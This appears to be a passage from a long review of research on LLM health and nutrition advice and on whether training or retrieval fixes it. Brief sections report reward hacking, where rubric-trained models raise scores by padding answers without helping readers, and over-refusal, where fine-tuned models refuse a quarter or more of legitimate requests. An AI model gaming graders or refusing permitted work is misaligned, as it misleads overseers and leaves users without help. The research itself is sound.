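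Other studies of diet plans have reached mixed conclusions. Bilen and colleagues cite a systematic review in which most studies found ChatGPT's dietary advice satisfactory, and some found it as good as a dietitian's. They also cite a study of ChatGPT-4o's weight-loss menus in which carbohydrate supplied only about 23% of calories, compared with 52% in dietitians' menus. *ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management*, apparently the same study, included ketogenic menus, which are low in carbohydrate by design. The study's ChatGPT menus often had too much saturated fat and too little calcium, potassium and vitamin B1. They hardly varied with a person's weight or activity but changed noticeably when the researchers repeated a request.

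*OmniFood-Bench* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge from a photo how suitable a meal was for someone with a medical condition. The models had to choose between normal intake, controlled intake and avoiding the food.

| Model | Kidney disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40.7% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.1% | 28.6% |
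| Qwen3-VL 8B | 42.6% | 28.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 46.1% | 29.7% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so most of the diabetes scores are worse than chance. This may have little to do with medical knowledge, because the models were very bad at judging how much food was in a picture. GPT-5.1's estimates of portion weight for raw fruit and vegetables were off by 185% on average. In one example, it estimated about 30 grams of carbohydrate in a plate of sweet and sour pork that had more than 80, because it overlooked the sugar in the glaze. It then rated the dish acceptable in moderation for someone with diabetes.

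Jiang and colleagues determined the correct answers by applying numerical limits to the protein, fat and carbohydrate in each meal. They describe the limits as following authoritative health standards but don't name a guideline. Also, only a very large meal could exceed a daily limit on its own. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the models' answers follow clinical guidelines, but they are a good reason not to rely on these models to judge from a photo whether a meal is suitable for someone with diabetes.

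### When people use the advice

Most of these tests measure what a model writes, which doesn't always match how much it helps people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a randomised trial from Oxford in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. They had to identify possible conditions and decide what to do, such as whether to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

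| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. The researchers attribute this to the interaction between people and models, since the models could usually name the condition when given the whole scenario. Standard tests of medical knowledge, and even tests with simulated patients, didn't predict this failure.

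The models' own scores also support the distinction between facts and advice norms. The models nearly always identified a relevant condition but chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time, so a high score on medical facts is a poor guide to whether a model will recommend the right action.

Doctors also leave out useful advice from models. Wu and colleagues ran a trial in which 101 US doctors wrote plans for six cases each. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those with only conventional resources. But they often omitted good recommendations from the model, and they scored lower than leading models did alone. In cases where they used GPT-5.4, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average.

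Only one of the trials followed what people ate. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) recruited people to log their meals in an app for seven weeks in May and June 2024, and 81 finished. All of them used a chatbot that commented on their food diaries with prewritten messages. In one group, a small model, Llama 3 8B, reworded the messages to make them more engaging. In another, the model also offered counselling on problems such as stress eating.

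Neither addition produced a consistent benefit for diet, mood or engagement. Of Li and colleagues' 18 between-group comparisons of calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Yet in an earlier test, people had preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time. The trial is too small to rule out modest effects, and it tested an old model in a narrow role. It also provides little evidence about peer advice, because the counselling model had learned from expert-reviewed responses.

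#### The bromide case

The best-known case of harm from a chatbot's nutrition advice involves table salt. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he began hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

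A man who had read about the harms of salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

The doctors of a man who developed bromism after seeking diet advice from ChatGPT never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell what he asked or whether ChatGPT warned him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. When Live Science asked OpenAI for comment for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company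 pointed to its terms of service, which state that its services aren't meant for diagnosis or treatment.

The case makes it plausible that a chatbot can contribute to serious harm by answering a question without finding out its purpose. It doesn't show how often that happens or whether the chatbot recommended eating bromide. It is also a poor example of forum-style advice, because a model could have learned from a chemistry text that bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The idea of cutting out chloride altogether seems to have been the man's own.

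### Whether the errors match peer advice

The diet plans for teenagers are the most likely place to find errors that lean toward forum advice. Low-carbohydrate diets are popular online, and Bilen and colleagues suggest that training text about them may explain the plans. They didn't test this or count how often web pages recommend such diets to teenagers.

The protein amounts in the same plans are evidence against a simple forum explanation. The four teenagers weigh about 77 kilograms on average, so the gym rule would give them about 170 grams a day, but the chatbots' plans contained roughly 87. If the models had absorbed popular diet advice indiscriminately, their plans would probably have come closer to the gym rule, although a request about weight loss may not elicit that rule as strongly as one about building muscle.

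Many of the unsafe answers that Draelos and colleagues found look like ordinary medical advice given to the wrong person. The dietitian cut 500 calories a day for teenagers with obesity, and eating more potassium is standard advice for people with high blood pressure and healthy kidneys. A model could have learned either recommendation from a guideline and left out the exceptions. The suggestion to give babies water could be folk advice, but Draelos and colleagues didn't check where it was common.

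Draelos and colleagues found that the four chatbots more often failed on different questions than on the same ones, with correlations of only 0.26 to 0.38 between pairs of chatbots. If all four had learned the same bad advice from the same web pages, they should have failed on the same questions. All four did give problematic answers to nine of the 222 questions, compared with about two expected if their errors had been unrelated. Shared training text could explain that overlap, but some questions are hard to answer without more information. A strict doctor could also produce the same pattern, since one doctor rated all four answers to each question.

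The evidence conflicts on whether chatbots are too slow or too quick to suggest seeking care. Some of the chatbots in that study failed to mention cancer as a possible cause of swollen glands or a change in bowel habits, which could encourage someone to wait, as forum users often advise. The models in the late-2026 triage test mostly made the opposite mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged more than a quarter of benign cases and missed only about one serious case in 50. But that test used clinical summaries, and a model might respond differently to a patient's casual message.

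Some models also withhold information that a forum would probably supply. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions in answers on a scale from 0 to 4. On nine questions about harm reduction, or making risky activities less dangerous, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8, with the maximum of 4 on one question, and Claude Opus averaged 0.7. The samples are small, and some scores are based on a single answer. Still, such omissions don't fit the idea that models copy the risk tolerance of drug forums, whose users tend to say too much.

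The severe omissions that Wu and colleagues found don't show whether models draw on forum advice. A model might have left out a follow-up appointment because forum users are relaxed about seeing doctors, or because the doctor asking could be expected to arrange one. Doctors also wrote the questions in clinical language, the style least likely to bring out forum advice.

### Other reasons for weak nutrition answers

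Chatbots' nutrition answers were among the worst in the *BMJ Open* audit, which mentions forums and social media in the training data as a possible cause. Another possible explanation is that many questions about food and long-term health lack good trials, because few people will follow an assigned diet for ten years. A confident answer to such a question may get a low grade even if no better answer exists, and two experts might grade it differently.

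Stem cells were also among the chatbots' worst topics, though people probably discuss them much less than dieting on forums. Clinics sell stem cell treatments for conditions where trials haven't shown that they work. Thin evidence combined with heavy marketing could explain the poor results on stem cells, sports performance and nutrition without any contribution from peer advice. Marketing alone wouldn't explain the results, since people also sell alternative cancer cures and the chatbots did well on cancer.

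The support ratio may also be a partial explanation, since people probably rebut false claims about vaccines much more often than bad advice about sports supplements. But two of the cancer claims that Jia and colleagues counted, about Gerson therapy and fluoride, had majority support in Dolma. If the support ratio were the main cause, the chatbots should have done worse on cancer than they did, unless the audit asked about claims that web pages debunk more often.

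Diet plans pose an additional problem because the model has to choose foods and portions that add up to a suitable calorie total. Bilen and colleagues cite one study in which ChatGPT missed calorie targets even when the researchers stated them, and another in which stating the target made the errors much smaller. Arithmetic errors alone should make plans too large about as often as too small, but most of the teenagers' plans were too small. Something else must have lowered the totals, perhaps popular diet advice or the request to lose weight.

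Researchers could separate thin evidence from peer influence by choosing four kinds of nutrition question.

| | Peers commonly give different advice | Peers have no common advice, or agree with the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence behind the guideline | Errors here point to peer influence | Few errors expected |
| Weak evidence behind the guideline | Either cause could produce errors | Errors here point to thin evidence |

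For example, the question of whether to take folic acid before and during early pregnancy belongs in the top right, because trials strongly support taking it to prevent certain birth defects and the advice is widely known. If a chatbot made most of its errors in the bottom row, more or better guideline text might not help much, because those guidelines would be based on little evidence.

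## Whether further training corrects the answers

The fifth premise is that later correction is unreliable. One way to correct a model is to train it further, and researchers have done this with medical text, example answers and graded answers. The training improved some models' medical knowledge, and in one experiment it made models far better at rejecting a false premise. It is less clear whether such models stop repeating peer advice, because most of the tests measure exam knowledge or overall answer quality.

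### What each kind of training can change

Continued pretraining trains a model to predict the next word in text from one field, which can teach it facts that were rare or missing in its original corpus. Fine-tuning on examples mostly changes how a model uses information it has already learned, such as by training it to question a false assumption before answering. Reinforcement learning against criteria written by clinicians rewards whole answers, so it can also change what they include.

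The invented example of a casual question about protein shows why the difference matters. In that example, "pound" had a probability of 0.73, partly because there was an 80% chance that the question came from a lifting forum. Suppose a developer continues pretraining on guidelines until the model learns that health agencies never write "pound", while forums still write it 90% of the time. The probability only falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. Suppose the developer instead fine-tunes the model to answer casual questions as a health agency would, which cuts the forum's weight from 80% to 10%. The probability then falls to 0.135, although the model has learned nothing new about protein.

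In real training, enough medical text should also make a model more likely to treat any health question as the start of a medical document. But another limitation of guidelines as training text is that they seldom mention the peer advice they conflict with. For example, a page that gives the protein limit for kidney disease supports the right answer but doesn't correct the gym rule.

### Meditron

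Meditron, from 2023, was an early attempt to improve a general model by training it on guidelines and research papers. Hernández Cano and colleagues started from the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model. They continued pretraining on their medical corpus and mixed in about 1% general text so that the model wouldn't lose what it had learned in its original training.

| Score for the 70-billion-parameter version | Llama 2 | Meditron |
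|---|---|---|
| Average on medical exam and research questions | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on similar questions | 67.2% | 69.0% |
| Nutrition exam questions, after fine-tuning | 77.7% | 76.4% |
| TruthfulQA, health | 69.1% | 81.8% |
| TruthfulQA, nutrition | 68.8% | 77.9% |

More than half of the 2.5-point gain in the first row comes from PubMedQA, a test that supplies the abstract of a research paper and asks a question about it. Training on millions of abstracts is good practice for that task, but few patients need a model to answer questions about an abstract.

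In trials with the smaller model, the guidelines probably did little to improve scores. When the researchers added guidelines and abstracts to a mixture of full papers and general text, the average score rose from 56.2% to 58.9%. All of that gain came from PubMedQA, while small gains and losses on the other three tests cancelled out. The added material also contained about 50 times as much text from abstracts as from guidelines. The scheme for repeating higher-quality papers hardly helped either, raising the average for the papers from 54.6% to 54.7%, and the researchers left it out of the final model.

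The TruthfulQA results are more relevant to peer advice because those questions target popular misconceptions. Meditron did better than Llama 2 on both health and nutrition. The percentages are consistent with sets of only 55 health questions and 16 nutrition questions, so the gains amount to about seven more correct answers on health and one or two on nutrition, although the smaller model gained three on nutrition, rising from 12.5% to 31.3%. This is some evidence that training on medical text can displace popular myths, but not enough to show how well.

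Continued pretraining gave Meditron more medical knowledge. Hernández Cano and colleagues still advise against using it in medical applications without further adaptation and testing, including randomised trials, because it is not yet adapted to deliver that knowledge appropriately or safely.

### Medical models against their base models

Later comparisons were less favorable to Meditron and similar models. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built on. Because a prompt's layout can affect a model's answers, the researchers tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples for each model and used the best one. They counted only statistically significant differences.

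| Medical model compared with its base model | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Without worked examples, the larger Meditron tied with Llama 2 on eight of 13 sets of medical knowledge questions and did worse on the other five, partly because of the format of its answers. When the researchers restricted each model to an answer letter, Meditron did better on four sets, tied on six and did worse on three.

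These results conflict less with the original ones than they seem to. Hernández Cano and colleagues reported averages without testing whether the differences were significant, and an average gain of two or three points can easily disappear once each model gets the prompt that suits it best. Jeong and colleagues also found a small benefit. After they fine-tuned both models in each pair on questions like those in the test, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 points higher on medical knowledge, but no better on clinical notes.

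The gains were probably small partly because general models had already learned much of the same material. Jia and colleagues found results consistent with this when they tested medical models on hospital shorthand. Medical training helped models based on Llama 2 but not those based on the newer Llama 3. Among the Llama 2 models, the larger Meditron expanded 81% of the abbreviations correctly, compared with 73% for its base model. MeLLaMA gained the most, rising from 61% to 84%, and its developers had trained it on real hospital notes, which are almost absent from the web. Continued pretraining seems to help most when it adds material the original corpus lacked. Guideline documents are rare on the web too, but news articles and patient leaflets repeat much of their advice, so adding the documents may give a model less new information than it seems.

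#### Newer medical models

The latest medical models compare better with their base models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, roughly how often a model beats the others. On questions that software can grade, Google's MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 50.2%, compared with 46.1% for the general Gemma model of the same size. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma had a win rate of 37.8%, compared with 32.1% for the general model. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) also found that the small MedGemma outperformed its base model, scoring 53.3% on US licensing exam questions, a gain of 6.8 points.

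Not every pair followed this pattern. Baichuan M3, a large Chinese medical model, did slightly worse than its base model on questions that software can grade (59.8% against 60.3%) but clearly better on open-ended ones (56.8% against 51.6%). For another pair, Ling Flash and AntAngelMed, *Medmarks* contains two sets of figures, one with a clear gain and one with almost none. General models from OpenAI and Google still led both rankings, though their developers may have trained them on a lot of medical material too.

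*MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, either from memory or with source material supplied. Model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher than Gemma's when both worked from memory. With sources supplied, neither the judges nor human experts found a significant difference. The extra medical training apparently improved recall more than judgement. Better recall helps with facts such as the protein limit in kidney disease, but less with deciding when a sore knee needs a doctor.

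#### A study of retrieval described as training

*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, a Penn State paper by Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), describes a test of retrieval with no further training. The researchers added to each question the five most similar passages from a collection of medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and research papers. Penn State's press release, *Calling Doctor GPT*, instead states that they trained four models on this material to see whether the answers would become more valid and less harmful.

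The paper also has no validity or harm scores for the altered models. Physicians rated 212 answers from the ordinary versions of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B, and judged 76.2% valid and 67.3% not harmful. For the versions with retrieval, seven medical professionals and students only compared answers with those of the ordinary versions and chose the more clinically appropriate one. They preferred ordinary Gemini in 136 of 140 cases and ordinary Llama in all six, and had no significant preference between versions for either ChatGPT model. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether further training corrects the answers.

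### Medical training and false premises

Training on medical text alone doesn't seem to stop models from accepting a false premise. Jia and colleagues tested medically adapted models, as well as the four general ones, on their 12 disputed claims.

| Answers that supported the claim | General models | Medical models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10% | 17% |
| Question that presupposes the claim | 31% | 27% |

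The medical models did worse on direct questions and slightly better on presupposing ones, but chance could explain both differences. If all seven medical models from the shorthand test took part, their 17% is about 14 of 84 answers, compared with 5 of 48 for the general models. Most of the medical models also came from base models outside the general group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. To do that, researchers would have to ask each medical model and its own base model the same 24 questions.

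Even so, when a question assumed a disputed claim was true, more than a quarter of the medical models' answers accepted it. More medical knowledge wouldn't prevent this if models explain a false claim because the user asked them to.

### Fine-tuning models to reject a false premise

*When Helpfulness Backfires* tested fine-tuning as a remedy for this kind of failure. The researchers asked models to write a letter warning people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and telling them to take the generic version instead. The advice makes no sense because the two are the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen are.

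All the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter in all 50 cases, and Llama 3 8B did so in 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but in fewer than half of the cases. When the researchers added a line to the prompt allowing the model to refuse and another telling it to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason.

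Users can't be expected to add such lines to their questions, so the researchers tried to train two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, to reply well without them. They fine-tuned both on 300 good replies, covering 50 pairs of drug names, that larger models had written with the help of the extra lines. They then tested the two models on 100 requests about cancer drugs.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
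|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, rejected | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, rejected with the correct reason | 5% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, rejected | 30% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B, rejected with the correct reason | 0% | 70% |

The habit carried over to singers, writers and places that have two names. That is impressive transfer from 300 examples about drugs, because a model could not have learned singers' stage names from them. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed.

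Still, all of these tests use requests that treat two names for one thing as two different things. "Which detox tea is best?" contains a different kind of false premise, as does a lifter's assumption that a gram of protein per pound suits everyone. About a fifth of GPT-4o mini's rejections and 29% of Llama's also lacked the correct reason, so the models may partly have learned to refuse anything that resembles the training requests. A developer could check whether this method works on peer advice by fine-tuning a model on questions that assume the protein rule, then testing it on questions about fasting or when to see a doctor.

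### Rewarding answers that meet doctors' criteria

Researchers now use HealthBench's criteria to train models as well as test them, with the points an answer earns serving as the reward. Unlike exam questions, the criteria can include points for asking about kidney disease or telling someone to go to hospital.

*ClinAlign* (2026) reports that training of this kind raised scores on HealthBench and on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers outside medicine. Criteria drafted by software helped, and those corrected by physicians helped more. Scores for medical reasoning changed little, and the paper concludes that the method mainly improves helpfulness and safety. This is encouraging for peer advice because most of the norms in question, such as when to recommend a doctor, depend less on difficult reasoning than on what a model includes in its answer.

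Detailed criteria are expensive because doctors have to write a new set for every question. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) therefore extracted general criteria that apply to many questions, and used them both as rewards and as instructions in the prompt. General criteria may miss specific mistakes, though. A grader that doesn't know the protein limit can check an answer against "states that 176 grams is too much for this patient" but not against "gives accurate advice".

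#### Unseen questions and unseen topics

Researchers usually test such models on questions held out of training, but these often come from the same benchmark as the training questions. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained on a random 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and tested on the other 1,000. *MetaRubric* (2026) used conversations outside HealthBench Hard for training and the Hard ones for testing. Neither split holds out a whole topic. A random 1,000 conversations will cover much the same subjects as the other 4,000, and the same group of doctors wrote the criteria for both. A stricter test would leave every nutrition conversation out of training and then score the model's nutrition answers.

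Coverage matters because this training favours one answer over another only when the reward scores them differently. As with sycophancy, training multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is its extra reward over the alternative and β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. Suppose a model gives the gym rule to lifters with kidney disease 40% of the time, and a criterion penalises this enough to make Δr/β equal to −2. The odds fall from 0.67 to 0.09, so the model gives the gym rule about 8% of the time. If no criterion concerns protein and the two answers otherwise score equally, Δr is 0 and the rate stays at 40%. If answers with the gym rule tend to be shorter and clearer, and the criteria reward clarity but don't cover protein, the rate rises.

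#### Scores that rise without better answers

A model can also earn points in ways that don't help the reader, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers repeated their analysis on HealthBench and found the same patterns, but weaker. They link the difference to the balance of the criteria. In HealthBench, 76.1% of criteria reward including something in the answer and 22.5% reward leaving something out.

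That balance still favours adding material. An answer that states the protein limit in one paragraph and recommends a gram per pound of body weight in the next can earn the points for the limit, and it loses points only if a criterion penalises that recommendation. Criteria meant to correct peer advice would therefore have to penalise the popular wrong answer as well as reward the right one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) covers medical models trained on criteria like these. The concern, as its title suggests, is that a model's scores can rise while its answers get worse. The paper warns that its own models are not validated for clinical use and shouldn't give medical advice. One safeguard is to have clinicians who haven't seen the criteria compare answers from before and after training.

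It is hard to tell how much health training of this sort has improved commercial chatbots. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's scores rose much more on HealthBench Professional than on the original HealthBench. Training on health conversations could have produced the larger gain, but so could better general reasoning. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to publish scores for the same model with and without the health training.

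### Longer conversations, casual phrasing and revised guidelines

A correction is reliable only if it holds up beyond a single well-written question. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested medical safety in Japanese over three-turn conversations, using a range of strategies to elicit unsafe answers. It compared two medical models with the general Qwen models they were fine-tuned from.

| Safety score (higher is safer) | General model | Medical version |
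|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 |

Both medical versions scored below 4.0 by the third turn. The larger one also lost more in fine-tuning, so the limitations of small models can't fully explain the loss. The testers were trying to trick the models, and may have been harder to resist than a user who mentions that everyone at the gym eats twice as much protein. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with more medical training will hold its position better.

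There is less evidence on casual phrasing. Jeong and colleagues tested models on exam questions, abstracts and clinical notes, none of which reads like a forum post. The presupposing questions from Jia and colleagues are closer because they are short and plain, and medical training made little difference on them. Since HealthBench doesn't vary the style of a question, a model could gain ten points on it while the gap between its performance on clinical and forum phrasing stayed the same or grew. Developers could easily check this by measuring the gap before and after training.

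Revised guidelines are a problem for any method that stores advice in a model's parameters. A developer can train a model further on the new edition, but this doesn't delete what the model learned from the old ones. For ME/CFS, that includes 14 years of text recommending graded exercise. Suppose a corpus contains 300 documents that recommend the therapy and 100 that advise against it. If the model's answer depends on the support ratio, the developer would need to add more than 200 documents, or repeat the new guideline that many times, to make the new advice more common.

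Neither the Meditron evaluations nor the drug-name experiment included a guideline that changed between training and testing. The 630 patient cases that Bergamaschi and colleagues built around recent changes in medical advice would be a good starting point for testing this. Researchers could train a model on the updated guidelines, then count how many answers follow the new advice and how many follow the old, and check whether answers got worse where the advice hadn't changed.

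### Side effects

Training a model to refuse bad requests can make it refuse good ones. After the drug-name experiment, the researchers gave the two fine-tuned models 20 requests that deserved a normal answer, including some about real drug recalls. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. The paper describes this as a successful balance because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic. But a chatbot that refuses a quarter or more of such requests is a poor source of health information. With a sample of 20, Llama's true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

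Ordinary medical fine-tuning can instead make a model too willing to comply. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit. UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on clinical questions rewards a model for always answering, which may weaken the tendency to refuse that it learned earlier. Controlling a robot differs greatly from answering questions about diet, but a habit of always answering would also make a model more likely to give a 1,000-calorie meal plan to someone who has mentioned an eating disorder.

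Deliberate safety training may prevent this. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that MedGPT, a medical model designed with safety in mind, scored high on both safety and effectiveness, while every general model scored lower on safety than on effectiveness. But MedGPT differs from those models in many other ways, so its safety training may not be the only reason for the difference.

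## Whether retrieving guidelines corrects the answers

With retrieval, a model can take a protein limit from the guideline instead of from what it learned in training. A model's answers agreed with the guideline far more often when researchers gave it the one guideline it needed. The benefit was much smaller when software had to find the right page among millions, and some strong models did worse than they had without any documents.

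### The chain from question to advice

Whether retrieval corrects an answer depends on which sources the software may search, which passages it finds, whether the model follows them over what it learned in training, and whether the advice fits the person. In the earlier question from the 80-kilogram lifter with worsening kidney disease, KDIGO suggests 64 grams of protein a day with a ceiling of 104, while the gym rule gives 176.

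To make a collection searchable, software cuts each document into passages and converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It converts the question in the same way and scores each passage p against the question q:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The model receives the highest-scoring passages, usually between one and 16. The formula does not measure whether a passage is true, current or meant for someone with kidney disease.

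| Link | What has to happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The collection includes KDIGO's guideline | It has only the US dietary guidelines, which give 96–128 grams |
| Passages | The search returns the paragraph on protein in kidney disease | "A gram per pound" matches a fitness article better |
| Use | The model follows KDIGO, not the gym rule | It mixes the two and recommends 0.8 grams per pound, or 141 grams |
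| Fit | The model applies the paragraph to this person | It leaves out the 104-gram ceiling, which matters because the disease is getting worse |

If each of the four steps succeeded 90% of the time, all four would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). But a model may also answer correctly without retrieved guidelines, so the fair comparison is with the same model answering the same questions without them.

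### Handing the model one guideline

The most impressive results come from studies in which the researchers chose the source and left little or nothing to search for. In *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a complete European guideline on hepatitis C. They asked it 20 questions, some of which it could answer only from the guideline's tables, and had experts grade the answers.

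| What the model received | All questions | Questions about tables | Clinical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 43% | 28% | 20% |
| The guideline as published | 67% | 44% | 52% |
| Cleaned text, tables as data files | 78% | 60% | 72% |
| Consistent structure, tables as lists | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| The same, with tailored instructions | 99% | 96% | 100% |

Supplying the guideline raised accuracy by 24 points. Preparing it for the model and refining the instructions added another 32, so a developer who only uploads a PDF may miss more than half of the benefit. Newer models probably read tables better than GPT-4 Turbo did. The test covered a single disease, and two of the researchers wrote the questions.

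In *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, an overlapping team (Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with a search step. They divided the same guideline into paragraphs and had GPT-4 Turbo answer 15 questions unaided, with the best-matching paragraph, and with the ten best matches. Four of the guideline's authors judged 37% of the unaided answers fully accurate, compared with 82% of those based on one paragraph and 92% of those based on ten. The corresponding figures from four hepatologists who had not worked on the guideline were 50%, 60% and 93%. One paragraph was evidently often not enough, even though every paragraph in the collection came from the right guideline.

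The same problem could affect the kidney question. If the system retrieved the paragraph suggesting 64 grams but not the one setting the 104-gram ceiling, the model would have only half of KDIGO's advice. Passages that are too short make this more likely. When Giuffrè and colleagues split the guideline into sentences instead of paragraphs, the answers were much less similar to those the experts had written.

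### When retrieved text and learned knowledge conflict

A guideline that contradicts the training text is a harder test, because the model has to override advice repeated many times in that text. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 within a week of the World Health Organization publishing new hepatitis B guidelines on 29 March 2024. They used five invented patients for whom the old and new editions give different recommendations.

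Without the 2024 edition attached, GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 one. Seven doctors judged 51% of its recommendations consistent with the newer edition. That share rose to 91% when the researchers attached the document, even though GPT-4 had just answered the same question without it in the same conversation.

Retrieval has its clearest advantage over training when guidelines change. A developer can replace one file instead of adding hundreds of documents to the training data to outweigh, for example, the old advice on graded exercise. The developer does have to remove the old file, because a similarity search doesn't rank NICE's 2021 guideline above its 2007 one for being newer.

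The hepatitis B test made it unusually clear which text GPT-4 should follow, because every question named the WHO guideline and asked what it recommended. The person with kidney disease asks only whether to eat like everyone else at the gym, without naming a guideline. The study's five cases are also too few to establish how often a model would keep giving the old advice.

Models can also make the opposite mistake of following a retrieved passage that has nothing to do with the question. *Accuracy and Consistency of LLMs in the Registered Dietitian Exam* (Azimi, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 1,050 practice questions for the US dietitians' exam, asking each one five times. Its retrieval collection drew on 125 books, articles and guidelines that the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics recommends for the exam.

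| Model | Score without retrieval | Score with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.8% | 89.7% |

The changes were small, but they were worst on 392 exam questions about nutrition care, which include diets for particular illnesses. Gemini's average number of errors on these questions rose from 26 to 36. GPT-4o also made more errors, although Claude made slightly fewer. Azimi and colleagues suspect that the search returned irrelevant passages.

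Gemini sometimes treated those passages as the only source it could use. Asked about diet for patients on the antibiotic linezolid, it replied that the supplied text did not contain the answer. In 5,250 attempts with retrieval, it failed to choose any option 63 times. The researchers did not report this problem for its unaided answers. Its score fell by the equivalent of about 59 answers, so these failures could account for the whole decline. Declining to answer might be safer than guessing when a chatbot user asks about their kidneys, but in this exam it lost marks on questions the model could probably have answered unaided.

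None of these studies directly compared a guideline with peer advice. A researcher could do so by giving a model KDIGO's paragraph and a gym blog together, in random order, and recording which figure it recommends. Repeating the test with the blog rewritten as a clinical summary would show whether the model prefers the guideline's content or only its style. Models often accepted false claims in discharge notes, so they might also accept the blog's figure when it is presented in a clinical style.

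### Searching a large medical library

Most real systems have to search for the right guideline among many other documents. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how well this works. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions that patients had asked on an online consultation platform and 100 in the style of US medical licensing exams, each with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then made 80,482 judgements about the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

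The library combined 23.9 million research articles from PubMed, 29.9 million passages from Wikipedia, a set of textbooks and reference articles, and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines. If each PubMed article counts as one passage, guidelines make up only about 1.3% of the collection, though the other sources are research papers and reference works rather than blogs.

For each question, the researchers listed the facts that an adequate answer must contain and checked whether the 16 best-matching passages supplied them. Only 22% of the passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. Retrieval worked better for patients' questions than for exam questions, but it still found no useful passage for a quarter of the patients' questions. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book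 character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of them in its answer.

Retrieving guidelines made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. Both models also left out more of the required facts, and the researchers traced these omissions to the search.

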